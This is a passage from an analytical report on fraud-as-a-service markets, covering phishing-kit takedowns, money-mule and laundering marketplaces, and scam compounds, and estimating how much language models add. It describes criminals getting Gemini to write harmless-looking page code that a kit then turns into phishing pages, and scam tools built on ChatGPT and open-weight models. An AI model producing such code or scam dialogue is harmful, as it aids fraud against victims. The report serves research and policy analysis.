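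That conclusion is less certain than it appears. Outside the 8.8% of accounts active in three or more stages, the median account posted twice and stopped within a day, so many of the apparent specialists were only brief visitors. The bank-fraud and laundering communities shared 259 members. Sundriyal and colleagues would expect 892 by chance, but their method gives the same expected overlap whether a community has 2,000 members or 15,000. Adjusted for size, the number expected by chance is only about 140, so the two groups overlap more than expected. People who defraud banks seem to need some knowledge of laundering even in a market where they can hire a launderer.

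### What happened after takedowns

When police close a service, they remove one supplier while the victims, banks and other criminals stay roughly the same. A takedown is therefore a natural experiment, though few takedowns have before-and-after counts.

The takedown of the Outsider phishing kit is the best documented. In June 2026 the FBI, working with Google and the network company Lumen, seized the kit's main servers, an online shop, about $100,000 from its payment wallets and thousands of domains (web addresses). The security firm Group-IB had linked more than 10,000 domains to the kit before the seizure and found more than 700 new ones afterwards. If the earlier domains appeared evenly between December and May, that is nearly 1,700 a month. Mascellino reports 700 new pages "within a month of the disruption", which would mean a fall of about 60%. If the 700 domains instead built up until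 Group-IB published its research in September, the fall was about 85%. Either estimate could be too high, because customers who changed the kit's file names or moved to a competitor would have disappeared from Group-IB's count while still phishing.

Some customers probably carried on because they had working copies of the kit on their own servers. Lighthouse seems to have depended more on a central system. SecurityWeek's *Google Says Chinese ‘Lighthouse’ Phishing Kit Disrupted Following Lawsuit* reports that days after Google sued Lighthouse's operators in November 2025, they told customers that complaints had shut down their cloud server, and Google declared the service closed. Ford Merrill, a researcher who tracks these groups, told Krebs on Security that he expected the operators to disappear for a while and return, perhaps under another name.

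Outsider was already operating by then, having started in July 2023, just as Russian Coms was operating before police closed iSpoof. Customers could buy a substitute in both cases, so each closure probably moved some business to a competitor. No one has published monthly figures for the competitors, so the amount is unknown.

Customers also switch services without police action. By the middle of 2026, criminals had begun leaving CoGUI, a kit used mainly against people in Japan, for a rival called Iron Man, months before Microsoft obtained a court order against both in October. The two shared so much infrastructure that Microsoft suspects common developers or close cooperation (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals*). Apparent competition in this market may sometimes be one group of sellers changing its brand.

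Microsoft's operation also hit YAM Store, a marketplace for fraudulent Microsoft and Google accounts, and disabled more than 20,000 accounts connected to it. Disrupting a shared supplier might reduce phishing more than closing one kit, as the drop in phishing after Freenom's closure suggests. But Microsoft acted in mid-October, too recently for reliable figures on the effects.

Takedowns also expose customers. The FBI used one of Outsider's Telegram bots to collect information about its subscribers. Police arrested several LabHost users in the days before they seized the site and warned hundreds more that their activities were known. A subscription leaves a record with a seller whom the police may catch, whereas running an open-weight model on a criminal's own computer does not. For criminals who worry about arrest, the benefit of dropping a subscription is therefore larger than its price.

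### AI inside the kits

Google called Outsider an AI-powered operation, and its complaint describes AI being used for web design. The kit's makers gave customers step-by-step instructions for getting Google's Gemini and other AI platforms to write the code for an ordinary-looking web page. Customers then pasted the code into Outsider, which added everything needed to turn it into a page that steals visitors' details.

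Gemini is a closed model, but its developer's safeguards don't help much when requests look like small web-design jobs, as The Hacker News reports that these did. An open-weight model would have done the same job without refusals, but Gemini produced hardly any, so releasing a model's weights adds very little for this task.

The kit's AI feature didn't add much either. With more than 290 templates, customers already had pages for most of the brands worth impersonating, and Iron Man offered more than 2,300 templates. The AI instructions were useful for brands outside the catalogue, which LabHost's staff had previously handled as special orders. Customers used the AI platform themselves, so Outsider's makers apparently had no AI running costs to pass on. We don't know how many of Outsider's 9,000 websites began as AI-written code, so we don't know how much harm the feature caused.

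In late June 2026 a New York federal judge barred the operation from having its members use Gemini and other AI tools for text-message scams, according to Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*. Google doesn't know the defendants' real names, according to CyberScoop's *FBI takes down massive China-based cybercrime network that caused $1.9B in losses*. The order therefore works mainly through Google's ability to close accounts, which wouldn't stop the defendants from using a downloaded model.

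EvilTokens was more ambitious, with AI tools that searched compromised inboxes for ways to make money. It compromised more than 12,000 inboxes in over 10,000 organisations and also used AI to tailor its messages, according to Microsoft's account in Slashdot's *Microsoft Helps Take Down Massive Automated, AI-Powered Phishing-as-a-Service Platform* (2026). A year's subscription cost $7,500 including the joining fee, about three times as much as a year of Outsider. AI can't explain the whole difference, because access to a company's email is usually worth more than a card number, so a kit aimed at companies could charge more anyway. Still, the AI may have been worth paying for because it could search thousands of messages for the one about an unpaid invoice, which is skilled work that no template can do.

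Evidence of open-weight models inside phishing kits is thinner. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Supercharges Attacks in Cybercrime's New 'Fifth Wave'* reports Group-IB's claim, from January 2026, that criminals were building such models into tools that choose targets, write the lures and send them. Buyers of earlier kits had to set up mail servers and victim lists themselves, so these tools would remove one obstacle for beginners. But Group-IB sells defences against them, and the most advanced product it described, in which AI agents run a whole campaign and adjust it based on the results, still seemed to be in testing. The available models have improved a great deal since then.

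### Getting the message delivered

Phone companies and handset makers try to stop fraudulent calls and texts before they reach people. AT&T blocks or labels billions of robocalls and spam texts a month and helps trace calls to their source. Google's filters intercept more than 10 billion malicious messages a month. These totals don't show what share gets through. In the two weeks to 1 June 2026, Outsider's network sent Android users 2.5 million messages with links to its sites, and Android users flagged 55,000 spam texts from it, about one for every 45 messages.

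Criminals' efforts to avoid filtering are better evidence that it hurts them. An Outsider campaign that impersonated Singapore's transport authority told recipients how to get around their own phone's spam filter. Lighthouse customers have been setting up fake online shops and advertising them on Google and Meta, and Merrill thinks the main advantage is that they don't have to send any messages. YAM Store offered accounts by age and subscription type, so criminals were willing to pay for a sender that looked established. Text-message gangs also need hardware, and Axios' *Google sues China-based scam operators flooding Americans' phones* (2025) mentions phones, modems and SIM cards.

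A language model can vary the wording of a message, which may get some texts past filters that detect repetition. It can't supply a SIM card, a phone or a ten-year-old email account, and several other parts of these frauds also depend on equipment or access.

| Task | What the services supplied | What a language model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Fake pages | Hundreds of templates, or a page to order | Duplicate nearly all of it and add missing brands |
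| Wording and translation | Message templates for many countries | Duplicate it and tailor it to each person |
| Setting up and fixing the kit | Automatic installation, support by chat | Duplicate most of it |
| Software for intercepting codes | Built into the kit | Write much of it |
| Entering a code before it expires | Live operators | Possibly replace the operator |
| Phones that hold stolen wallets | Sellers' partners | Nothing |
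| A trusted caller number | A spoofing subscription | Nothing |
| Sending texts and email | Phones, SIM cards, aged accounts | Vary the wording |
| Talking to the victim | Hold music and a voice changer | Replace the caller |

Live interception combines software, labour and equipment. The software was never very scarce, since Trend Micro mentions that security testers had tools with similar functions. A current model that writes code could probably build something comparable for a person with modest skills. Once a victim types in a code, someone has to use it within minutes on a phone set up for the purpose. An AI agent might take over the work of watching the panel and choosing the next screen, but the fraud would still need phones and people to carry them into shops or sell them.

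Spoofing depends on a telephone company accepting a call with a false number. Generating text can't arrange that, but a subscription did for £350 a month. A model that can hold a convincing phone conversation would therefore compete with the women whom the Dartford organiser employed to make the calls, not with a service like Russian Coms. With unlimited minutes on a trusted number, it could make as many calls as the fraudster's mules could handle.

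## Market measurements: money mules and laundering marketplaces

Phishing kits and spoofed phone lines rent for a flat fee, but launderers take a share of the stolen money and can run out of accounts. Since cash-out is probably the main bottleneck, estimates of uplift depend heavily on how much laundering capacity is for sale.

### From the victim to the organiser

When a caller persuades a victim to make a bank transfer, the money arrives in a mule's account, which investigators call a first-layer account. The gang moves it on immediately because the victim may complain within the hour and the bank may freeze whatever is left. In the next stage, layering, launderers split the money, pass it through ordinary-looking accounts and recombine it elsewhere. Layering once had to wait for banks to clear payments but now takes seconds, according to *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*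 (2026), which uses Indian banking data. Finally, someone withdraws cash or buys cryptocurrency, often USDT, a digital token that the company Tether pegs to the US dollar. The launderers deduct their share and send the rest to the organiser.

Victims of investment scams often buy cryptocurrency themselves and send it straight to the gang, so the gang doesn't need a first-layer bank account. But because a blockchain is a public ledger, anyone can follow the coins from the victim's payment onwards, and an exchange or Tether can freeze them. The gang therefore still pays someone to swap tainted coins for clean money.

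In an analysis republished by Asia Times, the cryptocurrency-tracing firm Chainalysis sorted the Chinese-language laundering trade into six types of service. Together they took in $16.1 billion in 2025, about $44 million a day.

| Service | What it does | Days to handle its first $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| "Black U" dealers | Sell stolen cryptocurrency at a discount | 236 |
| "Running point" brokers | Rent people's bank, wallet and exchange accounts to receive money | 843 |
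| Informal currency desks | Exchange money without identity checks | 1,136 |
| Money mule teams | Move money between accounts, or between cash and cryptocurrency | 1,277 |
| Swapping and mixing services | Exchange one cryptocurrency for another and obscure its origin | 1,790 |
| Gambling services | Pass money through bets, some of them rigged | Not yet reached |

The mules carry most of the legal risk. Brokers' advertisements warn recruits that they bear all the legal consequences and financial losses if the authorities step in. Chinese prosecutors brought cases against 3,032 people over cryptocurrency laundering in 2024, according to AML Intelligence (2026). The organiser needn't put his name on any of the accounts, and he mainly worries that the launderer will keep the money.

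Stolen cryptocurrency sometimes sells for 10–20% below the market rate because the buyer takes the risk that it will be frozen. Someone who pays $85 for $100 of stolen coins breaks even if 15% of them are frozen, so buyers presumably expect to lose less than that. The gang's cost is the discount plus whatever the dealer keeps.

Work that needs a person on the spot is priced differently. One mule team's advertisement promised same-day service only if it had people available, and added 30,000 yuan, about $4,220, for long trips. That surcharge exceeds a $4,000 payment, so such trips make sense only for large or pooled sums. The invented gang in the earlier arithmetic paid a 30% fee, which is higher than the discount on stolen coins. But that discount applies to money already in cryptocurrency, while money from a bank transfer must first pass through mules, who also take a cut.

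### Finding mules and losing them

People under 30 account for 57% of recorded money mule cases in the UK, and people under 21 for 17%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026*. FinTech Global's *UK fraud hits record high as AI accelerates crime* reports that recruiters find mules on social media with fake jobs, business opportunities and offers to overpay for items the mules are selling online. A seller who accepts such an offer presumably returns the difference, unknowingly passing on stolen money.

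Cifas, a non-profit through which British firms share fraud cases, recorded more than 13,000 mule cases in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier, according to its *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud*. That implies about 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025. Cifas counted more than 22,000 for all of 2025, which leaves about 14,300 for the second half. If the half-year and full-year figures cover the same kind of case, the increase came in late 2025 and filings fell slightly in early 2026. Cifas introduced a separate filing category for mules in 2025, which probably explains much of the increase.

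Mule filings fell by 17% in the first half of 2025, which analysts attributed to guidance encouraging firms to treat vulnerable customers more carefully, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat*. The filings count only the mules that banks caught and chose to record, so they are a poor guide to how many mules gangs can find.

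India's numbers are far larger. *Cyber Slavery Infrastructures* (2025) reports that authorities there identified 376,386 first-layer accounts between May 2023 and July 2024, and that banks and police were flagging 4,000 mule accounts a day. The first figure averages about 820 a day, so either the daily figure includes accounts further down the chain or the rate had risen steeply by the end of the period. A steep rise is plausible, because banks have since received a list of more than two million first-layer accounts from a government registry.

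*Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* describes mule accounts as cheap to open and disposable once a bank has spotted them. An account that takes one large payment and is emptied the same day has served its purpose, even if the bank closes it the next morning. Gangs therefore need a steady supply of accounts. According to the Indian figures, recruiters were replacing hundreds of lost accounts every day, and possibly thousands.

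### Markets that hold the money

The risk of being cheated is greatest with launderers, because the customer hands over everything he has stolen. Guarantee marketplaces address this risk by acting as intermediaries. TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* (2026) describes the process. A vendor registers with the marketplace's administrators and pays a security deposit. When he agrees a deal, he and the customer meet an administrator in a private chat room, and the customer's payment goes into escrow. The administrator releases it once the vendor has delivered. The administrator also settles any dispute and can compensate the customer from the deposit.

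The deposit limits how much a vendor can gain by cheating. TRM Labs, another tracing firm, puts deposits at thousands of dollars for cybercrime services and tens of thousands or more for laundering. Recorded Future, a security company, found that most vendors deposit much less, between a few hundred dollars and a thousand. But its *Tajin Group* (2026) describes a phishing and laundering gang that claimed a deposit of nearly $209,000. A customer could trust a gang with that much on deposit with a six-figure sum, which good reviews alone would not justify.

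Vendors also sell stolen data, SIM cards, aged social media accounts and fake investment sites, but laundering dominates. It was the largest of nine merchant categories on Xinbi Guarantee, a leading marketplace, according to an investigation by the tracing firm Elliptic, reported by BeInCrypto. In a wider sample, *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024) classified more than six million Telegram messages advertising illicit goods and services, and found that 32% concerned money laundering and 8% financial fraud. The researchers found the Telegram accounts through advertisements that criminals had planted in search results, so the sample leans towards businesses that advertise that way.

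### Two closures and a third

The biggest marketplace was Huione Guarantee, which opened in 2021 as part of a Cambodian conglomerate and later changed its name to Haowang Guarantee. It handled at least $31 billion, more than 140 times as much as Silk Road, the best-known early darknet market, according to *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a RUSI article by Elliptic co-founder Tom Robinson.

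In May 2025 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, moved to cut the Huione group off from the American financial system. Telegram, the messaging app these marketplaces run on, then banned thousands of Huione's channels, and the marketplace announced that it was closing. TRM Labs reports that an attempt to move the marketplace's users to another messaging app largely failed. Merchants went instead to Tudou Guarantee, a rival on Telegram in which Huione owned a significant stake. Tudou handled another $14.6 billion before it closed in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese police.

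Xinbi lost its channels in the same Telegram purge but rebuilt them, and its daily inflows nearly doubled between 12 May and 22 December 2025. By the end of that year, Xinbi and Tudou together were handling close to $2 billion a month, and the Chinese-language marketplaces as a whole were larger than ever, according to Elliptic's analysis, quoted in *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market* (Schneier, 2026). Asked why it had left the new channels alone, Telegram replied that it no longer prohibited guarantee markets, because they gave Chinese users a way around capital controls, the state's limits on moving money abroad.

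Britain sanctioned Xinbi in March 2026, with little visible effect on its trade. The US Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* (2026) describes the broader American sanctions of 9 September, which covered Xinbi and the makers of the encrypted messaging app and digital wallet that Xinbi had been preparing as a fallback since June 2025. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) reports that American authorities announced warrants for Xinbi's Telegram channels the same day, along with the seizure of $52.8 million from 52 wallets with Tether's cooperation. Telegram finally banned Xinbi.

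Xinbi had been handling about $35 million a day, so the seizure equaled about a day and a half of its trade. Losing the channels probably hurt more, since more than 4,600 vendors were using the platform a week earlier. Xinbi's administrators told users they would switch to a different dollar token that is harder to seize. Robinson expected them to try to relaunch but thought sanctions would make it very difficult.

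It is too early to measure where the vendors went, but they have moved before. Tajin Group spent a year on a smaller marketplace, Dabai Guarantee, before it joined Xinbi in about May 2026. Recorded Future understands that marketplaces let a vendor use only one at a time, but Chainalysis found most vendors advertising on several. Both could be true if the rule covers registered shops but not advertisements. A vendor who already advertises elsewhere loses little when one marketplace closes, and Robinson counts dozens of near-identical marketplaces ready to take over. TRM Labs still thinks closures are worthwhile, because money is easier to follow outside a marketplace's wallets.

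### What the billions measure

Tracing firms identify who owns blockchain addresses, then add up the transfers to and from every address they have attributed to a service. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) has published an example of this method. Its reporters took addresses that a tracing service had labelled as Huione's, collected a year of outgoing USDT transfers, and found that many went to customer accounts at the exchange Binance. ICIJ explains that they then checked where those accounts forwarded the money, to confirm that the accounts belonged to Binance customers. ICIJ reports a total of more than $400 million in *Tracing firms say Binance’s clean up claims left out key crime stats*. Commercial firms explain less about their methods, and a Chainalysis spokesperson declined to detail the firm's when AML Intelligence reported on its figures.

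Blockchain analytics firms can count only the addresses they have labelled, so their totals grow as they label more. Chainalysis first estimated that criminals received $24.2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2023. A year later, its *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the estimate to $46.1 billion, partly because Chainalysis had added vendors who worked through Huione. Some of the annual growth it reports may therefore come from newly labelled addresses rather than more criminal activity. Comparisons with the latest year usually understate growth, however, because that year's data are always the least complete.

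Firms also count differently. In September 2026 the US Treasury put Xinbi's total since 2022 at more than $24 billion, while TRM Labs' *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (2026) gave more than $36 billion. TRM put incoming money at $17 billion, so its total apparently counts each dollar both when it arrives and when it leaves. In March, TRM Labs' *Xinbi Guarantee* (2026) had given $24.2 billion. The increase since then is about $71 million a day. Halving that to adjust for the apparent double counting gives about $35 million, which matches Robinson's daily figure. The two firms therefore disagree about Xinbi's earlier volume but roughly agree about its daily volume in 2026.

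None of these totals measures stolen money. The marketplaces also serve people evading China's capital controls and sell services unrelated to fraud, such as surrogacy. Vendors buy from each other, so the same dollars can be counted more than once. The $16.1 billion figure for laundering networks excludes the marketplaces to avoid confusing the venues with the launderers.

### Does cash-out limit fraud?

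The classic argument that fraud is limited by the ability to collect money comes from research on spam. Levchenko and colleagues followed purchases from spam advertisements and found that a handful of banks processed the vast majority of the payments, and that those banks were far harder to replace than web addresses or servers. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) cites this and later work to argue that fraudsters can generally add accounts and traffic cheaply, while ways of collecting money are scarce and slow to expand because they have to pass identity and regulatory checks.

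Mules still process payments by hand, and teams handle large transfers first and small ones when they can. They took more than five times as long as Black U dealers to handle their first billion dollars, but this comparison overstates the gap because their transfers between banks don't appear on a blockchain. On the forum that Sundriyal and colleagues studied, posts about laundering drew a median of four comments, more than posts about any other stage of fraud, which suggests that people find laundering hard.

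However, Black U dealers cleared their largest transactions in 1.6 minutes on average at the end of 2025, and most gangs can afford the 10–20% discount. A gang that loses a fifth of its takings to launderers earns less from each victim but still has good reason to look for more. The launderers' capacity has also grown for reasons unrelated to fraud. Tom Keatinge of RUSI, a British security think tank, told Chainalysis that wealthy people trying to get money out of China provide the funds that criminals need on the other side of the exchange. Their demand doesn't depend on the number of mules.

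Most of the evidence against a bottleneck concerns money already in cryptocurrency, while most of the evidence for one concerns bank accounts. The mule teams on Telegram advertise almost entirely in Mandarin and often refer to accounts in mainland China, so they would have been little use to the Dartford organiser, who needed British accounts. In the bottleneck formula, a gang whose victims pay in cryptocurrency can have almost as much cash-out capacity as it will pay for, while a gang that relies on local bank transfers must find more mules as its victims increase. A model that holds more conversations is therefore more useful to the first gang.

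Launderers' fees would be the best test of whether models are producing more willing victims than launderers can handle, because fees should rise if they are. Chainalysis gives a single range for the discount on stolen coins, with no earlier range for comparison, so the test would require someone to track prices over several years.

### Can AI supply the accounts?

A gang that is short of mules could open accounts itself, under invented or stolen names. Many banks let customers open an account remotely with a photograph of an identity document and a short video of their face. Image generators can produce the document, and a deepfake, which puts one person's face on another's video, may pass the video check. Criminals can also buy deepfake technology and help with getting past identity checks from vendors on the guarantee marketplaces.

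British figures show growth in identity fraud but not how much of it is due to AI. Identity fraud on personal instant and easy-access accounts rose by 455% in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Identity fraud makes up over half of record UK incidents in 2025*. Cifas recorded a rise of only 10% across all bank accounts, to just over 63,000 cases, so the 455% rise must be from a small base. Cifas also reports growing concern about synthetic identities, which combine real and invented details, and about digitally altered documents. Both existed before image generators, and launderers on the forum that Sundriyal and colleagues studied hardly mention AI.

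The right baseline for forged identities is a real person's account. A student who rents out his account passes the identity check with his own face, and the account may have years of normal use behind it, while a forged customer starts with no history. The uplift from forged identities should therefore be small where mules are easy to recruit, and larger for a gang that operates far from its victims or needs a hundred accounts at once. For these gangs, open weights could matter more than they did for building web pages, because a hosted service can more easily recognise a request to alter a passport photograph as suspicious than a request for a delivery-company page. A downloaded image model has no operator watching the requests.

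A language model might help more by recruiting mules. It could offer people jobs as a "transaction processor", answer their questions and tell them where to send the money, holding thousands of text conversations at once in the local language. This would ease the shortage of mules that limits gangs whose victims don't pay in cryptocurrency. But nervous recruits could still keep the money, report the approach or lose their accounts after one payment.

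### What banks have done

Identity checks are only a bank's first chance to stop a mule. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports that mule accounts often look legitimate when they open and for some time afterwards, and that banks can detect them only by looking at many features of their behaviour together. When the paper's detection system replaced a set of fixed rules at a working bank, the share of alerts that proved justified rose from 61% to 89%, so analysts waste less time on innocent customers. That share doesn't measure how many mules the system missed, and a system can increase it by raising fewer alerts.

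Other systems look for groups of linked accounts. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* notes that recruited mules often share addresses, postcodes or the people they pay. A gang that opens many accounts with AI-made identities would have to avoid the same overlaps to escape detection. India's central bank has released five years of transactions, about 400 million, for researchers to train such systems on. Only 2,683 of the 96,091 labelled accounts in the data are confirmed mules.

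British rules have also given banks a financial reason to look for mule accounts. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a transfer, up to £85,000, and the bank that received the money pays half. Before that, a bank with lax checks could host mule accounts at little cost. Mules seek out firms with weak checks. In a RUSI study of mule accounts that used Lloyds Bank data, a fifth of the money traced went through a single digital finance firm, according to Payments Industry Intelligence. Banks can also now hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before, which gives the victim time to reconsider.

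These rules haven't visibly reduced fraud. Investment fraud cases rose by 23% in 2025 and romance fraud cases by 22%, according to Which?, the British consumer group. Some of that increase may come from people who now report fraud because they expect their money back, so the rules could be working better than they appear to.

Gangs can also respond by changing how victims pay. Chainalysis found that scammers who cultivate victims for months have been sending less of the proceeds through large cryptocurrency exchanges and more through Chinese-language launderers, potentially because exchanges can freeze funds. Tighter checks on bank transfers give fraudsters a similar reason to ask for cryptocurrency from the start. A bank can then intervene only when its customer sends money to an exchange to buy the coins, and that payment goes to an account in the customer's own name.

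## Investigations of scam compounds

A gang whose victims pay in cryptocurrency can launder almost as much as it steals, so its income depends mainly on how many people it can talk to. Scam compounds in Southeast Asia use thousands of workers, many of them trafficked, to hold these conversations. A language model could do much of this work, but the added harm would depend on what the workers cost, how many conversations they already manage and which tools they already have.

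### Recruitment, shifts and quotas

Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan, accepted a job in Bangkok through a recruitment agency at home. In Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), he says that men abducted him at the airport and took him across the border to KK Park, a compound in Myanmar with heavily armed guards. He spent four months there. In Pulitzer Center's *Inside a Romance Scam Compound* (2025), another survivor, Gavesh, describes being driven north through Thailand at night, when he could follow the route only by reading road signs.

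Many recruits are educated people from countries with few jobs. When Thailand cut electricity to Myanmar's border towns in February 2025, compounds released some of their workers, and more than half of the first 260 to cross the river were Ethiopian, according to The Diplomat (2025). Other workers go willingly. In October 2025, about 50 South Koreans returned from Cambodia, where police had arrested them over several months and accused them of working for scam organisations (Associated Press, 2025). The same report describes 16-hour days and beatings for people who don't perform.

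*At This Office Park, Scamming the World Was the Business* (Beech) describes Shunda Park, a scam compound in Myanmar that opened in 2024 and had more than 3,500 workers. Rows of monitors sat under slogans such as "Keep going", and rooms for video calls were furnished with fake business books to look like a successful investor's boardroom. The Associated Press' *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border* (2026) reports that a compound at O'Smach in Cambodia covered 197 acres and held 10,000 workers.

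Workers follow scripts. In one that the Associated Press obtained after a raid in the Philippines, the scammer plays a senior employee of China's state oil company and persuades the target to invest in crude oil futures. Managers set quotas and punish workers who miss them. BTA's *Global Scams Technology* (2026) describes Ebisa, an Ethiopian engineer held at the Deko Park compound in Myanmar, who lost the sight in one eye after a beating and says overseers constantly punished him for missing impossible targets.

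Scam compounds are customers of fraud-as-a-service and buy much of what they need from outsiders. Militias lease land to the gangs and guard it, satellite companies connect them to the internet, software vendors supply chat tools, bulk accounts and temporary phone numbers, and launderers process the money. But the compounds use their own workers, kept on site and under guard, to talk to victims, which is the part of the fraud a language model would do.

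### The Associated Press and FRONTLINE investigation

In June 2026 the Associated Press and the American television programme FRONTLINE published an investigation of the technology behind the compounds. Reporters interviewed 58 victims and about three dozen current and former scammers from 19 countries, and reviewed tens of thousands of leaked files, photos and videos. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that studies security threats, analysed the software with them.

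Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026) opens with Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. He posed as "Ella", a 28-year-old Singaporean woman, and had four days to make each victim fall in love with her. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people through dozens of profiles, while supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month.

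He can't have talked to all 50,000 targets in a month, which would be about 1,700 a day, or one every 35 seconds of a 16-hour day. Even if he had started chatting with 100 new people every day, he would have chatted with about 3,000 in the month. More than nine in ten of his targets probably got only an opening message, which bulk-messaging software can send without a language model.

Koorimannil used KT, an AI translation and chat program that also monitored his performance, for the conversations that followed, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026). He says his captors beat him for poor results, and he eventually paid 500,000 rupees ($5,300) for his release. The other software in the investigation was 007TG, a suite of tools that scammers in the Philippines used. Between them, the two products translated dozens of languages, generated replies, helped workers play convincing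 characters and tracked their performance. Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* (2026) names ChatGPT as the most prominent model in these tools, followed by Google's Gemini.

TRM Labs traced cryptocurrency payments for the reporters and found that buyers of the tools had taken in tens of millions of dollars. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1589* (2026) reports that payments from April 2024 to December 2025 link 007TG to at least four scam networks, which together received at least $75 million. This sum doesn't measure the software's uplift, because the networks might have earned most of it with older tools, and nobody has compared their takings before and after they subscribed.

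The investigation also examined the compounds' internet connections. International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking nonprofit, obtained commercial advertising data that record devices' locations and internet addresses. Associated Press' *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* (2026) explains how reporters took 202,013 connections from four compounds and looked up which company had been responsible for each address. US-registered companies, including Cogent, AT&T, DigitalOcean and Oracle, carried one in five of these connections. Starlink, a satellite service, was the largest internet provider in Myanmar, including to the compounds.

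The connection data include only devices with location services switched on. A security firm found advertising fraud in the data, which the reporters removed where they could identify it. The data also can't show what a device was doing, so a message to a victim would look much the same as a worker's phone call home.

The reporters found no evidence that the American companies had broken the law. OpenAI and Google said they had robust programmes for stopping scammers, and OpenAI banned three accounts after seeing the reporters' material. Oracle said it was working with law enforcement. UpCloud, a Finnish firm with servers in the United States, reviewed its risk checks. The internet providers said they couldn't see the content they carried, and Starlink didn't answer detailed questions.

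Three accounts can matter even in an industry of this size, because a software vendor can serve many customers through one account. Closing that account would interrupt service to all of them until the vendor opened another or changed models.

### Which models the tools used

C4ADS published its own analysis, *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), four months before the news story. Di Girolamo interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines, then downloaded some of the tools and read the part of their code that runs on the user's computer.

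KT translates more than 100 languages through four commercial services: Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT and the Korean service Papago. The other three were available before ChatGPT, so a compound without language models could still have translated its chats. ChatGPT's uplift over those services is more natural conversation, which may matter a good deal when a scammer is trying to make a victim fall in love, but Di Girolamo didn't measure this uplift.

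KT's menu languages, which include Amharic, Oromo, Nepali, Sinhala and Burmese, suggest that it also helps compounds use workers from many countries. An ordinary Chinese exporter has little use for an Oromo menu, but a compound with many Ethiopian workers could use one. Di Girolamo concludes that operators can now recruit people regardless of the languages they speak. This makes trafficked labour easier to find and more useful. KT also translates the chat logs into Chinese, so overseers can read what everyone is writing.

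KT's roleplay chatbot lets a worker with little schooling pose as an engineer or a financier. The user gives it information about a profession, which it stores and uses to suggest replies. It answers in Chinese by default, even when the question is in another language, so it was probably more useful to Chinese-speaking staff than to someone like Koorimannil, whose native language is Malayalam.

Di Girolamo identified the bot as GPT-4 by asking it. This is weak evidence, because models can be wrong about what they are, and some open-weight models trained on ChatGPT's output have identified themselves as ChatGPT. OpenAI's bans show that scammers were using its models, but not that this bot ran on one.

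The evidence for open-weight models comes from 007TG. One of its products, CloudSeven, let employers watch workers' screens and get AI-written reports on their behaviour. Its code could call more than 20 models and hosting providers, including the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemma families, all of which have open-weight versions. CloudSeven accessed them over the internet, on other companies' servers. The code shows only that CloudSeven could use these models, and Di Girolamo couldn't establish which of them, if any, the monitoring function used.

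Still, Di Girolamo points out that the long list is useful because a customer who loses access to one provider can switch to another. Open weights make this easier because several hosts can offer the same model, so the customer can get identical replies from the next host.

| Task | Evidence from compounds | Type of model or product |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | KT, for over 100 languages | Commercial services, packaged by a vendor |
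| Playing a character | KT's roleplay chatbot | Commercial, if the bot was right that it was GPT-4 |
| Automatic replies | A 007TG product covering 15 platforms | OpenAI's models, possibly with others that encrypted code concealed |
| Watching workers | CloudSeven, from 007TG | Commercial and open-weight models available; the one in use is unknown |
| Face-swapping on video calls | Di Girolamo mentions deepfakes in general terms | Not stated |
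| Fake profiles | 007TG tools for creating and running accounts in bulk | Vendor's software; no model identified |

The evidence for face-swapping is the thinnest. Di Girolamo lists deepfakes among the technologies that workers rely on, but names no product. Shunda Park's staged boardrooms show that gangs held video calls, but not whether the callers used false faces. For fake profiles, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) documents that a Cambodian network used ChatGPT, a commercial model, to create its personas.

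None of these investigations found a compound running a downloaded model on its own machines. This is some evidence that compounds didn't need one, because they were already using commercial models with little trouble. But the investigators were also unlikely to notice one. The reporters set out to trace American technology, and Di Girolamo chose which 007TG products to study by how much data was available. When a model runs on a server inside a compound, there is no provider to ban an account or confirm the use. Only someone who had seen the server could report it, and most survivors worked at the chat desks.

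The tools are also old. 007TG closed in December 2025, after what it described as a hack, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4 was then, so a vendor could now build the same product without OpenAI.

### Estimates of workers and revenue

The UN human rights office estimates that around 300,000 people work in the industry across the region, according to Associated Press. The Japan Times (2025), in an article on the Myanmar compounds, reports a Thai police official's figure of up to 100,000. As a rough check on that figure, there were about 30 compounds along Myanmar's border with Thailand in late 2025, and they would hold 105,000 workers if each had as many as Shunda Park (3,500). However, Shunda Park may be larger than most, and outsiders have no payroll records to count from.

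Revenue is harder to estimate. An Associated Press (AP) story published by Fortune in April 2025 put the revenue of Asian scam operations at $40 billion a year, a figure apparently taken from a UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) report that month. In November, the headline of another AP story, on Myanmar's compounds, put the figure at $10 billion. The two figures may not cover the same countries or victims.

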